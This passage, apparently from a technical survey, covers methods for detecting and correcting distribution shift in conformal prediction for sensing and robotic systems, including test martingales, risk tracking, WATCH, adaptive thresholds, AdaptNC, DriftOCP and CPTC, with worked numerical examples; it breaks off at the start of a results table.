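Liu and colleagues combined the fixed reference set with shared starting wealth and compared this with the original method, which chooses its bets with a learning rule that adapts slowly after a long normal period. When simulated scores shifted by one standard deviation, the original method's median delay was 24 readings if the shift came immediately, but 216 if it came after 4,000 normal readings. In another test, the score was an image classifier's uncertainty about photographs, and the reference set held 1,000 images. When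 corrupted photographs followed 8,000 clean ones, the median delay was 245 images for the original method and 51 for the new one.

### Correlated frames

A test martingale may correctly reject exchangeability because readings are correlated over time, even though their source has not changed. The alarm is then useless to an operator who wants to detect drift. A robot that records ten frames a second and pauses in front of an unusual poster can collect twelve p-values near 0.02 in 1.2 seconds, enough to take the martingale's wealth past 100. If the readings were independent, the chance of twelve p-values in a row at or below 0.02 would be about 4 in 10^21.

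Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that time-correlated inputs make the martingale rise continuously even under normal conditions. Their sliding window limits this rise by discarding old p-values. They argue that frames within a short window differ mainly by random noise and so are roughly exchangeable with one another. Even if they are, the false-alarm guarantee also requires them to be exchangeable with the calibration frames, and frames from one moment on one road are not. The threshold for the window therefore has to come from trial runs.

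Luo and colleagues take one random image per episode, which removes the dependence within episodes but makes detection slower. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new observations to the test in shuffled batches so that their order within a batch doesn't matter. Shuffling doesn't help if a whole batch comes from one unusual place.

### Changes that the bets cannot detect

A martingale of this kind can also miss a change, because it depends only on the p-values and bets on only some of their features. The bet 1 + ε(p − 0.5) responds to their average. The range sensor might age until the spread of its errors doubles. If the monitor uses signed errors, large positive errors produce p-values near 0 and large negative ones produce p-values near 1, so the average stays at 0.5 and the martingale is not expected to grow, even though coverage falls from 90% to 59%. With absolute errors, the average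 p-value drops to about 0.3, and the martingale with ε = −1 reaches 100 after a little over 30 readings. Signed errors led to much faster detection on the wine data, but they would miss this kind of ageing.

Betting on the p-values cannot detect changes that leave them exactly uniform. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs an example from an input X and an outcome Y that are both normal with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.5. The score is the true probability density of Y given X, which is the ideal score for prediction. In this model, Y is on average half of X. If the means of X and Y jump from (0, 0) to (20, 10), that relation and the spread around it stay the same, so the scores keep the same distribution even though the data have moved far away. In a simulation with 10,000 examples on each side of this jump, the wealth kept shrinking. A much smaller jump,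 to (2, 2), breaks the relation, and the wealth grew past 10^255.

The undetected jump is a covariate shift that the model handles perfectly. The p-values remain uniform, so the prediction regions keep their coverage, and in the simulation they also kept their width. Hallberg Szabadváry concludes that the martingale detects only changes that disturb the conformal guarantee. That is reassuring for an operator who cares only about coverage, but less so for one who wants to know when a robot has left the area it was designed for. An attacker who knows the score and the original distribution might also be able to design a change that the martingale would not detect.

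A different score can reveal the jump. Hallberg Szabadváry mentions using the distance of each pair (X, Y) from the original mean, either as a separate score or mixed with the first. Monitoring two scores separately at a total false-alarm rate of 1% means raising an alarm only when one of them reaches a wealth of 200 instead of 100. Each additional score raises that threshold, and some other change may still go undetected by all of them.

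### The e-spacings test on gas sensors

Hao and Chan propose a test that uses the whole distribution of the readings instead of their average. It transforms the readings so that they are uniform on 0 to 1 if nothing has changed, sorts them, and finds the largest gap, or spacing, between neighbours. If the readings are uniform, the next one falls into that gap with probability D, the gap's width. If readings now rarely or never fall in some part of the range, a wide gap persists there, and readings fall into it less often than its width implies.

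The bettor replaces D with a prediction D̂, set to ln(t)/t at reading t. A reading inside the gap multiplies the wealth by D̂/D, and one outside it multiplies the wealth by (1 − D̂)/(1 − D). These factors average to 1 under uniformity, so Ville's inequality holds. At reading 100, for example, D̂ is 0.046. If the largest gap is 0.10 wide, a reading inside it multiplies the wealth by 0.46 and one outside it by 1.06. A second version bets on a group of large gaps, which suits broader changes, and a combined version switches to whichever has done better so far. On simulated data without a change, at a nominal level of 5%, the versions falsely rejected in 2% to 5% of runs.

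Hao and Chan applied the combined version to the 36-month gas-sensor record from San Diego. They took the first three of its ten batches as the reference and fitted a model of how the sensors respond to each gas and concentration. From the later batches they drew 120 measurements, up to three per gas in each batch. They compared the model's error on each of these with its error on a random reference measurement of the same gas. If the sensors hadn't drifted, the later error would be larger half the time.

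The new test rejected at the 17th measurement, in batch 5, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with the stricter schedule rejected at the 88th, in batch 9. A control stream made from leftover reference measurements produced no rejection. The result depends heavily on the random draws. When Hao and Chan repeated the analysis 1,000 times, the new test rejected within the 120 measurements in 91% of runs, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did so in 76%. Counting a run without a rejection as 120, the new test took about 69 measurements on average and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test about 98. The new test's typical advantage is therefore much smaller than in the single analysis. The method also needs the true gas and concentration for every measurement it tests, which a detector in the field would rarely have.

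## Telling harmful changes from harmless ones when labels are scarce

An operator who learns that a gas sensor has drifted still doesn't know whether it now makes more mistakes, because a change in the data and a rise in error can each happen without the other.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give an example of a change that does little damage. They added artificial fog of three densities to small photographs and passed them to a classifier designed to reach at least 90% coverage on clear images. Only the densest fog consistently reduced coverage by more than 5 points. By contrast, the range sensor with the knocked mount returns normal-looking echoes while its coverage collapses. An alarm triggered by any change in the inputs could therefore stop a robot in light mist but fail to stop it after the mount is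 knocked.

### Tracking the error itself

Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore monitor the error instead of the data. The operator chooses a bounded loss, for example 1 if the prediction region misses the true outcome and 0 if it doesn't. The risk is the average loss. The operator also chooses a tolerance ε_tol, the largest acceptable rise in risk. The method has three steps.

1. Before deployment, compute the average loss on held-out examples and add a margin for sampling error. This gives an upper confidence bound U on the original risk.
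2. During deployment, update a lower confidence bound L_t on the risk after each labelled reading. This bound has to hold at all times simultaneously, so that repeated checks don't accumulate false alarms.
3. Raise an alarm when L_t > U + ε_tol.

A false alarm can happen only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong. If U is wrong with probability at most δ_S, and L_t is ever wrong with probability at most δ_T, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T.

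In one simulation, 1,000 held-out examples gave a margin of about 2.5 percentage points. With the same margin and a tolerance of 5 points, a range sensor that originally missed 10% of the time would trigger an alarm once the lower bound on its current miss rate passed 17.5%. The method is designed to ignore smaller increases.

The readings must be independent, but their distribution may keep drifting. Under drift, L_t bounds the average risk since deployment began, so a long period of low risk delays detection of a later increase. Suppose the range sensor has given 10,000 readings with 10% misses when its spread doubles and misses rise to 41%. The running average then takes about 3,200 more readings to reach 17.5%. Starting a new test at every reading avoids this delay, but it limits only the average rate of false alarms.

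Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the risk at each moment instead of its average. Their test is a bet that the risk exceeds a permitted level ε. After each reading with loss z_t, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(z_t − ε),

where λ is the size of the bet. With ε = 0.10 and λ = 2, a miss multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a covered reading multiplies it by 0.8. These factors average to 1 when 10% of readings are misses. If misses rise to 41%, the wealth typically grows from 1 to 100 in about 16 readings. A rise to 15% is much harder to detect and takes about 380 readings even with the best fixed bet. As with other betting tests, a late change takes longer to detect.

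Timans and colleagues run one such test for each candidate threshold and discard a threshold when its test's wealth reaches the alarm level. If none remain, the model itself probably needs an update. The false-alarm guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so it doesn't cover an operator who keeps switching to whichever remaining threshold looks best. The guarantee also requires the risk to stay below ε at every step, given everything that has happened so far. The correlated range errors described earlier break this condition even when average coverage is 90%, because their misses cluster.

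### A loss of accuracy that martingales missed

Podkopaev and Ramdas also ran conformal test martingales on a shift they knew to be harmful. A classifier had to distinguish two overlapping groups of points. One group made up 25% of the first 100 points and 75% of all later ones. By the paper's formula, this change raises the classifier's error rate from about 13% to 26%.

Only a small fraction of the 50 simulated martingales detected the change, although it lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. When the new mix was present from the first reading, all the data were exchangeable, so the martingales had no change to detect. Under slow drift, the martingales behaved much the same whether the drift was harmful or harmless.

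The experiment tested only one martingale design, under difficult conditions. The reference set kept growing and held only 100 readings from before the change, so a larger, fixed set would probably have helped. The score also gave every correct classification the same value, so only the errors distinguished good performance from bad. More generally, a martingale's wealth measures evidence of change and can't be converted into lost accuracy, whereas the tolerance in risk tracking is stated in percentage points.

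### Correcting mild shifts and diagnosing severe ones

Prinster and colleagues designed their monitor, WATCH, to avoid alarms for covariate shifts that it can correct. WATCH runs two martingales in parallel.

1. The *input martingale* scores each new input by its distance from the nearest earlier one. It doesn't need true outcomes.
2. The *main martingale* scores the model's errors, so it does need true outcomes. It starts as an ordinary conformal martingale.
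3. When the input martingale passes a set level, a classifier begins learning to distinguish new inputs from old ones. Its output provides an estimate of how much more common each input has become, and the main martingale weights the calibration scores by this ratio.
4. The weighted p-value of a new reading is the share of the total weight that belongs to scores at least as large as its own. If only the inputs have changed and the weights are right, these p-values are uniform and the main martingale isn't expected to grow.

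Suppose 80 of 100 calibration errors come from matt walls and 20 from glass, and that 2 of the matt errors and 8 of the glass errors exceed 4 cm. A new error of 4 cm then has an ordinary p-value of about 0.10. In a building where half the readings come from glass, weighting each glass error by 2.5 and each matt error by 0.625 raises the p-value to about 0.21. Errors this large are more common there, so the new error is weaker evidence that the sensor has changed. The same weights also adjust the prediction regions.

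The two martingales together suggest what kind of shift has occurred.

| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| grows | stays low | mild covariate shift, which the weights correct |
| grows | raises an alarm | extreme covariate shift |
| stays low | raises an alarm | concept shift |

Prinster and colleagues tested the first case on a survey of medical spending, with a covariate shift after the 500th of 3,000 test readings. Ordinary conformal coverage rose after the shift, yet the ordinary martingale raised an alarm. WATCH narrowed the intervals, kept coverage on target and raised no alarm. In a second experiment, they brightened some images in a photograph dataset. The ordinary martingale soon raised an alarm even when fewer than half the images were slightly brightened. WATCH raised one only at the highest level, when 70% of the images were affected.

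They also compared its speed with that of risk tracking when the relation between input and outcome changed. The table shows the number of readings before an alarm, averaged over 200 runs. The methods in the first two columns had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, while those in the last two were set to average at least 20,000 readings between false alarms.

| Dataset | WATCH, lifetime limit | Risk tracking, lifetime limit | WATCH, average limit | Risk tracking, average limit |
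|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

With a lifetime limit, WATCH was three to five times as fast as risk tracking. Its lead was much smaller with an average limit, and there the two methods tied on bicycle rentals. WATCH was faster partly because its martingale uses the rank of every score, while risk tracking here counted only misses. But ranks also change when errors shrink. If a technician removes a 3 cm bias from the range sensor, the new errors are unusually small, and a martingale that bets on large p-values can raise an alarm.

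The diagnosis is less certain when two shifts happen together, as they do in fog. Both martingales could then grow, and WATCH would report only an extreme covariate shift, not the concept shift. An input martingale may also stay low because it has had too little time or is not sensitive enough to detect a shift.

Prinster and colleagues later corrected a gap in their theory. The false-alarm guarantee requires the weighted p-values to be independent, but the first four versions of the paper omitted an assumption needed to prove independence. The fifth version gives a counterexample with three observations and adds the missing assumption, *bag sufficiency*: once the set of past values is known, their order carries no further information about the next value. Independent readings satisfy this assumption even if their distribution shifts, so the correction doesn't affect the experiments. Successive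 camera frames violate it because each frame depends mostly on the one before it.

### Where a sensing system gets its labels

Risk tracking and WATCH's main martingale both need true labels, which many deployed systems receive late or never. Podkopaev and Ramdas's guarantee still holds when labels arrive in delayed batches, but the alarm comes later by at least the length of the delay.

A system that predicts motion gets its labels soonest. If a car predicts where a cyclist will be in one second, it can measure the cyclist's position a second later and compute the error. But that measurement comes from the same sensors the car used to make the prediction. If a knocked lidar places everything 5 cm too far to the left, the predicted and measured positions have the same bias, which cancels when the car subtracts one from the other. Comparing the two positions is therefore a good way to check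 the motion model but a poor way to check the sensor.

Air-quality monitors can use official stations as a reference. For *Data-Driven Calibration and Reference-Free Drift Detection for Multi-Modal Sensor Systems*, Mohandas Sivakumar, Segers and colleagues (2026) ran five low-cost devices at two sites in and near Brussels. At one site, the reference station was about 4 km away for ozone and nitrogen dioxide, and about 11 km away for airborne particles. Some of the measured error therefore came from real differences between the air at the site and at the stations.

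Labels from one device may not help another of the same design. For particles up to 10 micrometres across, a random forest correction had an average error of 5.1 micrograms per cubic metre on the device that supplied its training data. On other devices at the same site, the average error rose to 18.9, compared with 8.2 for the uncorrected readings. A few pairs of devices with very large errors account for much of this rise, but an operator wouldn't know which pairs without a local reference.

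A second sensor on the same robot can provide a measurement to compare with each reading. Lidar can check a camera's distance estimates, for example, but a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, and heavy rain may degrade both.

The readings that get labels may also be unrepresentative. A delivery robot might learn true distances only when it docks, always at short range and in front of the same matt panel. The tracked risk would then reflect only errors made while docking, and errors on glass could double without affecting it. To estimate the risk for all readings, the operator would have to measure the true distances for a random sample of them.

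### Monitoring without true outcomes

Without labels, a monitor can still compare different parts of the system. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, place one martingale on a robot's sensor inputs and another on its outputs. Both martingales use the recency classifier described earlier, which is trained to tell newer data from older.

One example is an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. If the camera degrades, the images become grainy, but the estimated deviations from the centreline should keep their usual distribution. At a new airport, both the images and the estimated deviations should change because the runway has a different width. An alarm on the inputs alone is therefore a reason to replace the sensor, while an alarm on the outputs is a reason to collect new data and retrain.

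In 100 simulated trials per condition, the monitors identified every shift correctly and raised no false alarms. They took about 15 readings on average to detect added image noise and 22 to detect a new airport, compared with 38 and 63 for conformal martingales. However, the simulated faults matched the assumptions behind the diagnosis. If a degraded camera also distorted the estimated deviations, the fault could look like a new airport, and the operator might retrain the model when the camera needed replacing.

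Mohandas Sivakumar and colleagues compare the sensors within a single device. For each sensor without an official reference, a random forest predicts the reading from all the other sensors. Four statistical tests then monitor the difference between the predicted and actual readings, and a weighted vote decides whether to raise an alarm. An alarm must persist for 15 consecutive samples.

The researchers had no record of real drift, so they added a steadily growing error to one sensor at a time, up to a quarter of its range. The monitor reliably detected this error in the sensors for ultraviolet light, temperature, humidity, carbon monoxide and the finest particles. It did less well on visible light, air pressure and volatile organic compounds. Detection depends on how well the other sensors can predict each reading. Temperature and humidity are easier to predict because each device measures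 both twice.

False-positive rates were high for carbon dioxide and volatile organic compounds. Mohandas Sivakumar and colleagues suggest this is because the monitor uses the same expected spread of prediction errors in all conditions, so a normal error in difficult conditions looks like a fault. Their tuning procedure heavily penalised settings that flagged more than 30% of healthy samples. That limit is high, because a monitor just under it could flag a healthy sensor for about seven hours a day.

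The rates are also per sample rather than per hour. The devices recorded about 25 times as often while charging, so charging periods weigh heavily in the results, and 15 consecutive samples could span 90 seconds or 37 minutes. The monitor doesn't identify the faulty sensor, because one bad reading disturbs the predictions for several other sensors. The study also didn't test several sensors drifting together, which is likely when they age in the same housing.

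### A warning from network security

In *The dashboard says “perfect”*, an audit of network traffic classifiers, Ahmed, Rahaman and colleagues (2026) show how badly monitoring without labels can fail. The classifiers label traffic as harmless or as one of six types of attack. The researchers trained them on traffic from 2017 and tested them on traffic from 2018, then did the reverse. The attack types had the same names in both years, but the attackers' tools had changed, and some attacks from 2018 resembled harmless traffic from 2017.

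The audit tested two common ways of estimating accuracy without labels. One counts how often the model's confidence exceeds a threshold set on the original data. The other measures how often two separately trained models agree. The worst model in the study classified all traffic as harmless, including every attack. Its true accuracy was 28.5% in one direction and 44.9% in the other, but the confidence method estimated 100% in all six trials that included it. This model also had the highest agreement score, because another model had failed in the same way. In 12 trials, the confidence method never picked the best model and the agreement method picked it twice.

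Conformal coverage also fell far below its 90% target. The original tree-based classifier averaged 15% coverage in one direction and 26% in the other, and a variant with transformed inputs reached only 1.6% in one direction.

The *abstention rate*, the share of cases in which the prediction region doesn't contain exactly one label, did respond to the shift. It should have been near 10% but rose to between 42% and 97% across the 12 trials. Ahmed and colleagues recommend it as an alarm that needs no labels. All 12 trials involved a severe shift, so they don't show how often the alarm would sound for a harmless one. The rates listed by model are for tree-based classifiers, not the network that missed every attack. A network with high confidence on every input could return one label each time, which would keep its abstention rate low.

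The study used one pair of datasets, three random seeds and traffic generated on test networks, so its figures don't predict how much coverage a robot would lose. The confidence method can fail in other settings too, because its accuracy estimate is 100% whenever the model's confidence stays above the threshold on every input, whatever the true accuracy.

### What inputs alone cannot reveal

Some concept shifts are undetectable by any monitor without labels. Suppose the aircraft's camera slips half a metre to one side. The controller steers until the runway looks centred again, and the images and estimated deviations return to their usual distributions. The aircraft is now half a metre off the centreline, but once it has settled there, neither of Hindy and colleagues' two martingales can detect the shift.

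The general argument compares two situations with the same input distribution but different true outcomes, so that the model works in one and fails in the other. A monitor without labels can use only the inputs and quantities computed from them, such as the model's confidence, the size of its prediction regions and its abstention rate. These have the same distribution in both situations, so an alarm is equally likely in both. If the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% when the model works, the chance of an alarm when the model fails is also at most 1%.

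Adding another sensor can make the change detectable. For example, the aircraft's position from a satellite navigation receiver would differ from the position estimated from the camera. But a monitor that compares two sensors can't detect an error that affects both equally, such as a shift in a bracket that holds two cameras.

A small number of true outcomes can reveal changes that the inputs don't show. The betting test above needed about 16 labelled readings to detect a doubling of the range sensor's spread. At ten readings a second, with one in a hundred chosen at random for a label, that takes just under three minutes, plus any delay in obtaining the labels. Detecting a rise in misses from 10% to 15% would take about an hour. Labelling readings this far apart also avoids most of the correlation between successive readings.

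## Adjusting thresholds, reshaping regions and restarting calibration

When labelled readings show that a sensor's prediction regions miss the true value too often, the system needs new regions. The simplest automatic correction moves the threshold slightly after each labelled reading, and most later methods build on it.

### Moving the threshold after each reading

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, vary the error rate at which the system reads the threshold from its stored scores. At reading t, the threshold is the 1 − α_t quantile of those scores. Once the true outcome arrives, the rule sets

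α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the region missed the outcome and 0 if it covered it, and γ is the step size.

With α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and a starting value of α_1 = 0.1, a miss lowers α_t to 0.1 + 0.01 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.091 and makes the next region slightly wider. A hit instead raises it to 0.101 and makes the next region slightly narrower. One miss cancels nine hits, so α_t stays level only when one reading in ten misses. Twelve misses in a row from the start take α_t below zero. The region then contains every possible outcome, so it cannot miss. If α_t rises above 1, the region is empty and always misses.

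These two extremes keep α_t between −γ and 1 + γ. The total change in α_t equals γ times the difference between the expected and the actual number of misses, so that difference is limited too. After T readings, for any sequence of data,

|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(γT).

In the example, the right-hand side is 91/T, or 9 percentage points after 1,000 readings and 0.9 after 10,000. A larger γ tightens this limit but makes the region sizes fluctuate more.

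Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on the daily volatility of stock prices, with γ = 0.005. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, coverage with a fixed α fell far below 90% during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rule, coverage over two-year windows varied no more than it would if each miss had occurred independently with probability 10%. They showed results for four of the 12 stocks they examined, which they chose because the fixed method failed on them, but the adaptive rule did well on all 12.

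### What a correct average can hide

The guarantee applies to the average over a long run, not to the next reading or to readings taken in the robot's current conditions.

Suppose the range sensor's stored scores come from daylight, and its error spread doubles at dusk. Of every 1,000 labelled readings, 900 are taken by day and 100 at dusk. With a very small γ, the threshold settles near 4.4 cm, which misses about 7% of the daytime readings and 37% of those at dusk. That gives 63 misses by day and 37 at dusk, which meets the target of 100 in 1,000. If dusk is also when most pedestrians are about, the miss rate is highest when misses are most dangerous.

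A larger γ shortens the bad period but doesn't remove it. With γ = 0.01, α_t has to fall from 0.1 almost to zero each evening, and it falls only when the regions miss. On average, the regions miss about 13 of the first 43 dusk readings, three times the intended number. When the light returns, α_t recovers by only 0.001 per hit, so the margins remain too wide for at least 90 readings. The extra hits in that period offset the extra misses at dusk.

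The rule also needs the true outcome after every prediction, so late or unrepresentative labels weaken it, just as they weaken risk tracking. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the rule's guarantee as weaker than those available when the departure from exchangeability is limited or known. It is weaker because it allows arbitrary data.

Choosing γ is also difficult, because theory favours a larger step when the ideal α_t moves faster, but nobody knows its speed in advance. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès run several copies of the rule with different step sizes. Their method, DtACI (dynamically tuned adaptive conformal inference), scores each copy by how closely its α_t matched the level that would just have covered the latest outcome. It then averages the copies, giving more weight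 to those that have done well recently. This removes the need to pick one γ, but the method still only makes regions larger or smaller.

### Errors that point in one direction

Some faults change the direction of errors as well as their size. A car with a soft left front tyre pulls to the left, and if its motion model doesn't account for this, the car repeatedly ends up left of its predicted position. A steady west wind likewise carries a drone east of its predicted position.

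Suppose the wind displaces a drone from its predicted position by 1 m on average, with a random error of standard deviation 0.2 m along each horizontal axis. A circle centred on the predicted position needs a radius of about 1.28 m for 90% coverage. A circle centred 1 m downwind needs a radius of only 0.43 m and has about a ninth of the area. The larger circle also makes a planner avoid space upwind that the drone will almost never enter.

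Tumu, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *AdaptNC*, therefore refit the score itself while the robot operates. Their method has five steps.

1. After every labelled reading, update the threshold with DtACI, using the scores from a window of recent readings.
2. At regular intervals, typically every 20 to 100 readings, give each past error a weight that fades with age. The rate of fading comes from DtACI. If its copy with γ = 0.01 has all the weight, an error 100 steps old counts for 37% of a new one. If the copy with γ = 0.1 has it, the same error counts for almost nothing.
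3. Estimate the density of the weighted errors, draw random samples from it, and keep the 90% of samples where the density is highest.
4. Fit the smallest convex shape around these samples. In two dimensions this is a polygon. The new score measures how far an error lies beyond the polygon's sides, so it is negative inside the polygon and zero on its edge.
5. Replay the recent readings. The system recomputes their scores with the new shape and runs the threshold updates again from the start of the window.

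The weights in step 2 resemble the fixed decaying weights described earlier, except that their rate of decay depends on the data. Step 5 is necessary because α_t was adjusted to suit the old score. Suppose α_t has fallen to 0.01 because the old circles were too small in the wind. The new polygon already allows for the wind, so α_t should return to about 0.1. Without a replay, it would stay low for many readings and the regions would be too large. After a different change of shape, they could be too small. Tumu and colleagues call this mismatch *coverage shock*.

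### How much smaller the regions become

Tumu and colleagues tested AdaptNC on three simulated tasks, with 50 runs of 6,000 steps for each and a target coverage of 90%.

- *Indoor localisation.* A robot on a 12 m by 12 m floor estimates its position from the signal strength of four wireless access points. Its model ignores obstacles and fading, which distort the signals in a way that changes over time.
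- *Social navigation.* A network predicts the movements of eight agents that avoid one another. The distance within which they take account of each other slowly grows.
- *Multirotor tracking.* A drone flies figures of eight while its actuators lose about 30% of their strength over ten simulated minutes. The predictor receives no information about the loss.

The table gives coverage, with the average area of the regions in square metres in brackets.

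| Task | AdaptNC | AdaptNC without replay | DtACI | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor localisation | 90.6% (27.8) | 94.8% (38.6) | 92.2% (43.1) | 97.1% (98.9) |
| Social navigation | 91.6% (43.6) | 87.9% (73.5) | 80.0% (52.7) | 3.0% (0.7) |
| Multirotor tracking | 92.5% (0.04) | 80.1% (0.07) | 87.4% (0.44) | 60.1% (0.21) |

The gain was largest for the drone. DtACI's average region had the same area as a circle with a radius of 37 cm, and AdaptNC's had the same area as one with a radius of 11 cm. Indoors, AdaptNC's average region still took up about a fifth of the floor, so the position estimate remained coarse.

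A shape fitted once and never updated did worse than a plain circle. In the multirotor test, a fixed shape optimised on the calibration data covered 0.7% of outcomes, while the circle used in ordinary split conformal prediction covered 60.1%. The fixed shape fitted the old errors so tightly that it left no margin for new ones.

DtACI's 80.0% in social navigation is consistent with its long-run guarantee, which holds only in the limit, for a version in which the speed of reweighting shrinks to zero. DtACI can therefore be well off target in a run of 6,000 readings. It averages several copies of the simple rule of Gibbs and Candès, which on its own, with γ = 0.01, could have been at most 1.5 points off target after that many readings.

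About 25% of AdaptNC's regions and 20% of DtACI's were infinite, meaning that they contained every possible outcome. The reported average areas are finite, so they must exclude or cap these regions. Infinite regions also raise the coverage figures, because they always contain the true outcome. If a quarter of AdaptNC's indoor regions were infinite, its finite ones covered about 87.5% of outcomes, compared with about 90% for DtACI. For the drone, the same calculation gives 90% for AdaptNC and 84% for DtACI. Tumu and colleagues argue that an infinite region is a useful sign of a major change, during which the robot can switch to a safer controller. However, a robot that had to do so for a quarter of its operating time would get much less work done.

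Computation is a smaller obstacle. On a desktop computer, updating the threshold took about 0.1 milliseconds and refitting the shape about 100 milliseconds.

In social navigation, refitting every 70 steps instead of every 100 raised coverage from 92% to 96% and made the regions smaller, while refitting every 130 steps lowered coverage to 88%. Indoors, less frequent refitting raised coverage. Tumu and colleagues describe these effects as predictable, but the tests suggest that an engineer would have to learn their direction separately for each task.

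The theory assumes that the drift eventually fades. The shape and size of the regions settle only if the weighted errors approach a fixed distribution. The proof of long-run coverage requires the replays to disturb α_t less and less on average. This holds, for example, if the changes of shape become small and few replayed readings lie close to the region's edge. The drone's actuators degrade until the end of the run, so the theorems do not guarantee its good results, which are evidence from simulation. Like the threshold rule, AdaptNC needs the true position after every prediction.

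### Restarting calibration after a detected change

AdaptNC discounts old errors gradually, but after an abrupt change it can be better to drop them at once. DriftOCP, an algorithm proposed by Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, does this whenever recent coverage moves too far from the target.

1. Process the readings in rounds of 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on.
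2. Keep the threshold fixed during each round, at the value calculated from the previous round's scores.
3. After each reading, examine every block of readings that began in the current round and ends now. Take the difference between the actual and the expected number of misses in the block, and divide it by the square root of the block's length.
4. If the result for any block exceeds a set level σ, start again with a round of three. The old threshold stays in use for those three readings.

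The square root in step 3 allows for chance, because random variation in the number of misses grows at that rate when readings are independent. Suppose an engineer sets σ = 2 and the range sensor's spread then doubles, raising misses from 10% to 41%. After 42 readings there are typically about 17 misses instead of 4, an excess of 13, and 13/√42 is just over 2. Five misses in a row would also push the ratio above 2.

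Checking every starting point catches changes that would otherwise cancel out. If coverage is too high in the morning and too low in the afternoon, the count for the whole day may look normal while the count since noon does not. The test uses only hits and misses, so a change in the images that doesn't affect coverage doesn't cause a restart. A long run of hits can cause a restart because it suggests that the regions have become too wide. With σ = 2, this takes about 400 consecutive hits.

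Restarting lowers coverage at first. After the first three readings, the new threshold is the largest of their scores, which covers the next reading only 75% of the time on average. This threshold applies to the next nine readings. The following round uses nine scores and does somewhat better, and coverage gets close to 90% once the scores come from a round of 81 readings.

### The best that any restart rule can do

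Liang and colleagues judge the algorithm by its *regret*. For each reading, they take the absolute difference between the target and the chance that the region covers the outcome, given the data so far. The regret is the expected sum of these differences over all readings.

Regret reveals coverage errors that cancel out in a long-run average. In the dusk example, coverage is about 3 points too high by day and 27 points too low at dusk. Average coverage is exactly right, but the average distance from the target is 5 points. Liang and colleagues give a more extreme case, a method whose regions contain either every possible outcome or none. If it returns every outcome nine times in ten, its long-run coverage is exactly 90%, but its regions carry no information about the outcome, and its average distance from the target is 18 points.

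For T independent readings with N abrupt changes, the regret of DriftOCP is at most of the order of √((N + 1)T), apart from logarithmic factors. Liang and colleagues also prove that no method that sets its thresholds from past scores can have a smaller worst-case order. The average distance per reading is the regret divided by T, so its bound is of the order of √((N + 1)/T). If constants and logarithms are ignored, this is 1 percentage point for 10,000 readings with no change, 2 points with three changes and 5 points with 24.

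The formula reflects how slowly a threshold improves. With k readings since the last change, its coverage is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√k. Each change resets k to zero, so frequent changes keep k small and coverage inaccurate.

For smooth drift, suppose the score distribution moves by ε per reading, measured by the largest gap between successive cumulative distributions. The best possible average distance is then of order ε^{1/3}, again for worst-case data. A threshold based on the last n readings has an error of about εn from drift and about 1/√n from chance. These errors are equal when n is about ε^{−2/3}, and each is then about ε^{1/3}.

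The ageing range sensor, whose spread grows by 1% a week, has ε of about 0.00003 if it gets one labelled reading an hour. The formula suggests keeping about 1,000 readings, or six weeks of data, which gives an average distance of about 3 points. With one labelled reading a day, the average distance is 9 points. Halving the distance requires eight times as many labels, so a better algorithm cannot make up for slow labelling.

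These results give only orders of magnitude, but the constants matter in practice. The theorem sets σ to 24√ln(4τ), where τ is the number of the round's first reading. For a 90% target, a system using this value could not restart before about its 17,000th reading, even if every region missed. Until then it would adapt only by moving to the next round. An engineer would need a much lower σ, such as the 2 in the example, but then the proved limit on regret would no longer apply as stated.

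The proof also assumes that readings are independent. If errors are correlated, misses cluster, and the detector would restart repeatedly even on a steady sensor.

A second version of the algorithm, DriftOCP-full, also retrains the model as data arrive. It calibrates only on the previous round but trains on all earlier readings, including those from before a change. Old data may still help the model learn how echoes relate to distance, even if they no longer describe the size of its errors. The regret has a similar form if replacing any one of m training examples changes the model's predictions by at most a constant divided by m. The drift term depends on changes in the data as a whole, not just in the scores, so it can be much larger.

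### Separate calibration for recurring conditions

Restarting calibration every evening would discard the daytime scores, and the system would have to collect them again the next morning. Sun and Yu (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points*, keep a separate set of scores for each condition instead. Their method, CPTC, estimates which condition comes next using a *switching dynamical system*, a model in which the world is always in one of a few states, each with its own behaviour. A known label such as day or night can replace this model.

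1. Before each outcome, the state model gives the probability of every state.
2. Each possible state gets its own forecast and prediction region, based on its own scores and its own α_t.
3. The system takes the fewest states whose probabilities add up to at least 1 − α and returns the union of their regions.
4. After the outcome arrives, the system draws one state at random according to the probabilities. It adds the new score to that state's set and updates that state's α_t by the rule of Gibbs and Candès.

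At noon the model might give day a probability of 98%, so only the daytime region is used. At dusk it might give 60% to day and 40% to night, so the region covers both. For the range sensor, the daytime threshold would settle at 4 cm and the dusk threshold at 8 cm, with 10% misses in each condition. At dusk the next evening, the 8 cm threshold is already set, so the burst of 13 misses doesn't recur.

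Sun and Yu tested CPTC on six datasets with a 90% coverage target. In two of them, a simulated ball bounces between two walls, with noise either in the observations or in the motion. A third simulates a system with three states. The other three contain real data: hourly readings from 963 road sensors, the hourly electricity use of 370 customers, and the tracks of six honey bees, whose dance switches among left turns, right turns and a waggle. The forecasts spanned 60 to 300 steps. The table gives coverage, with the average width or area of the regions in brackets.

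| Dataset | Fixed α | Adaptive α_t | CPTC |
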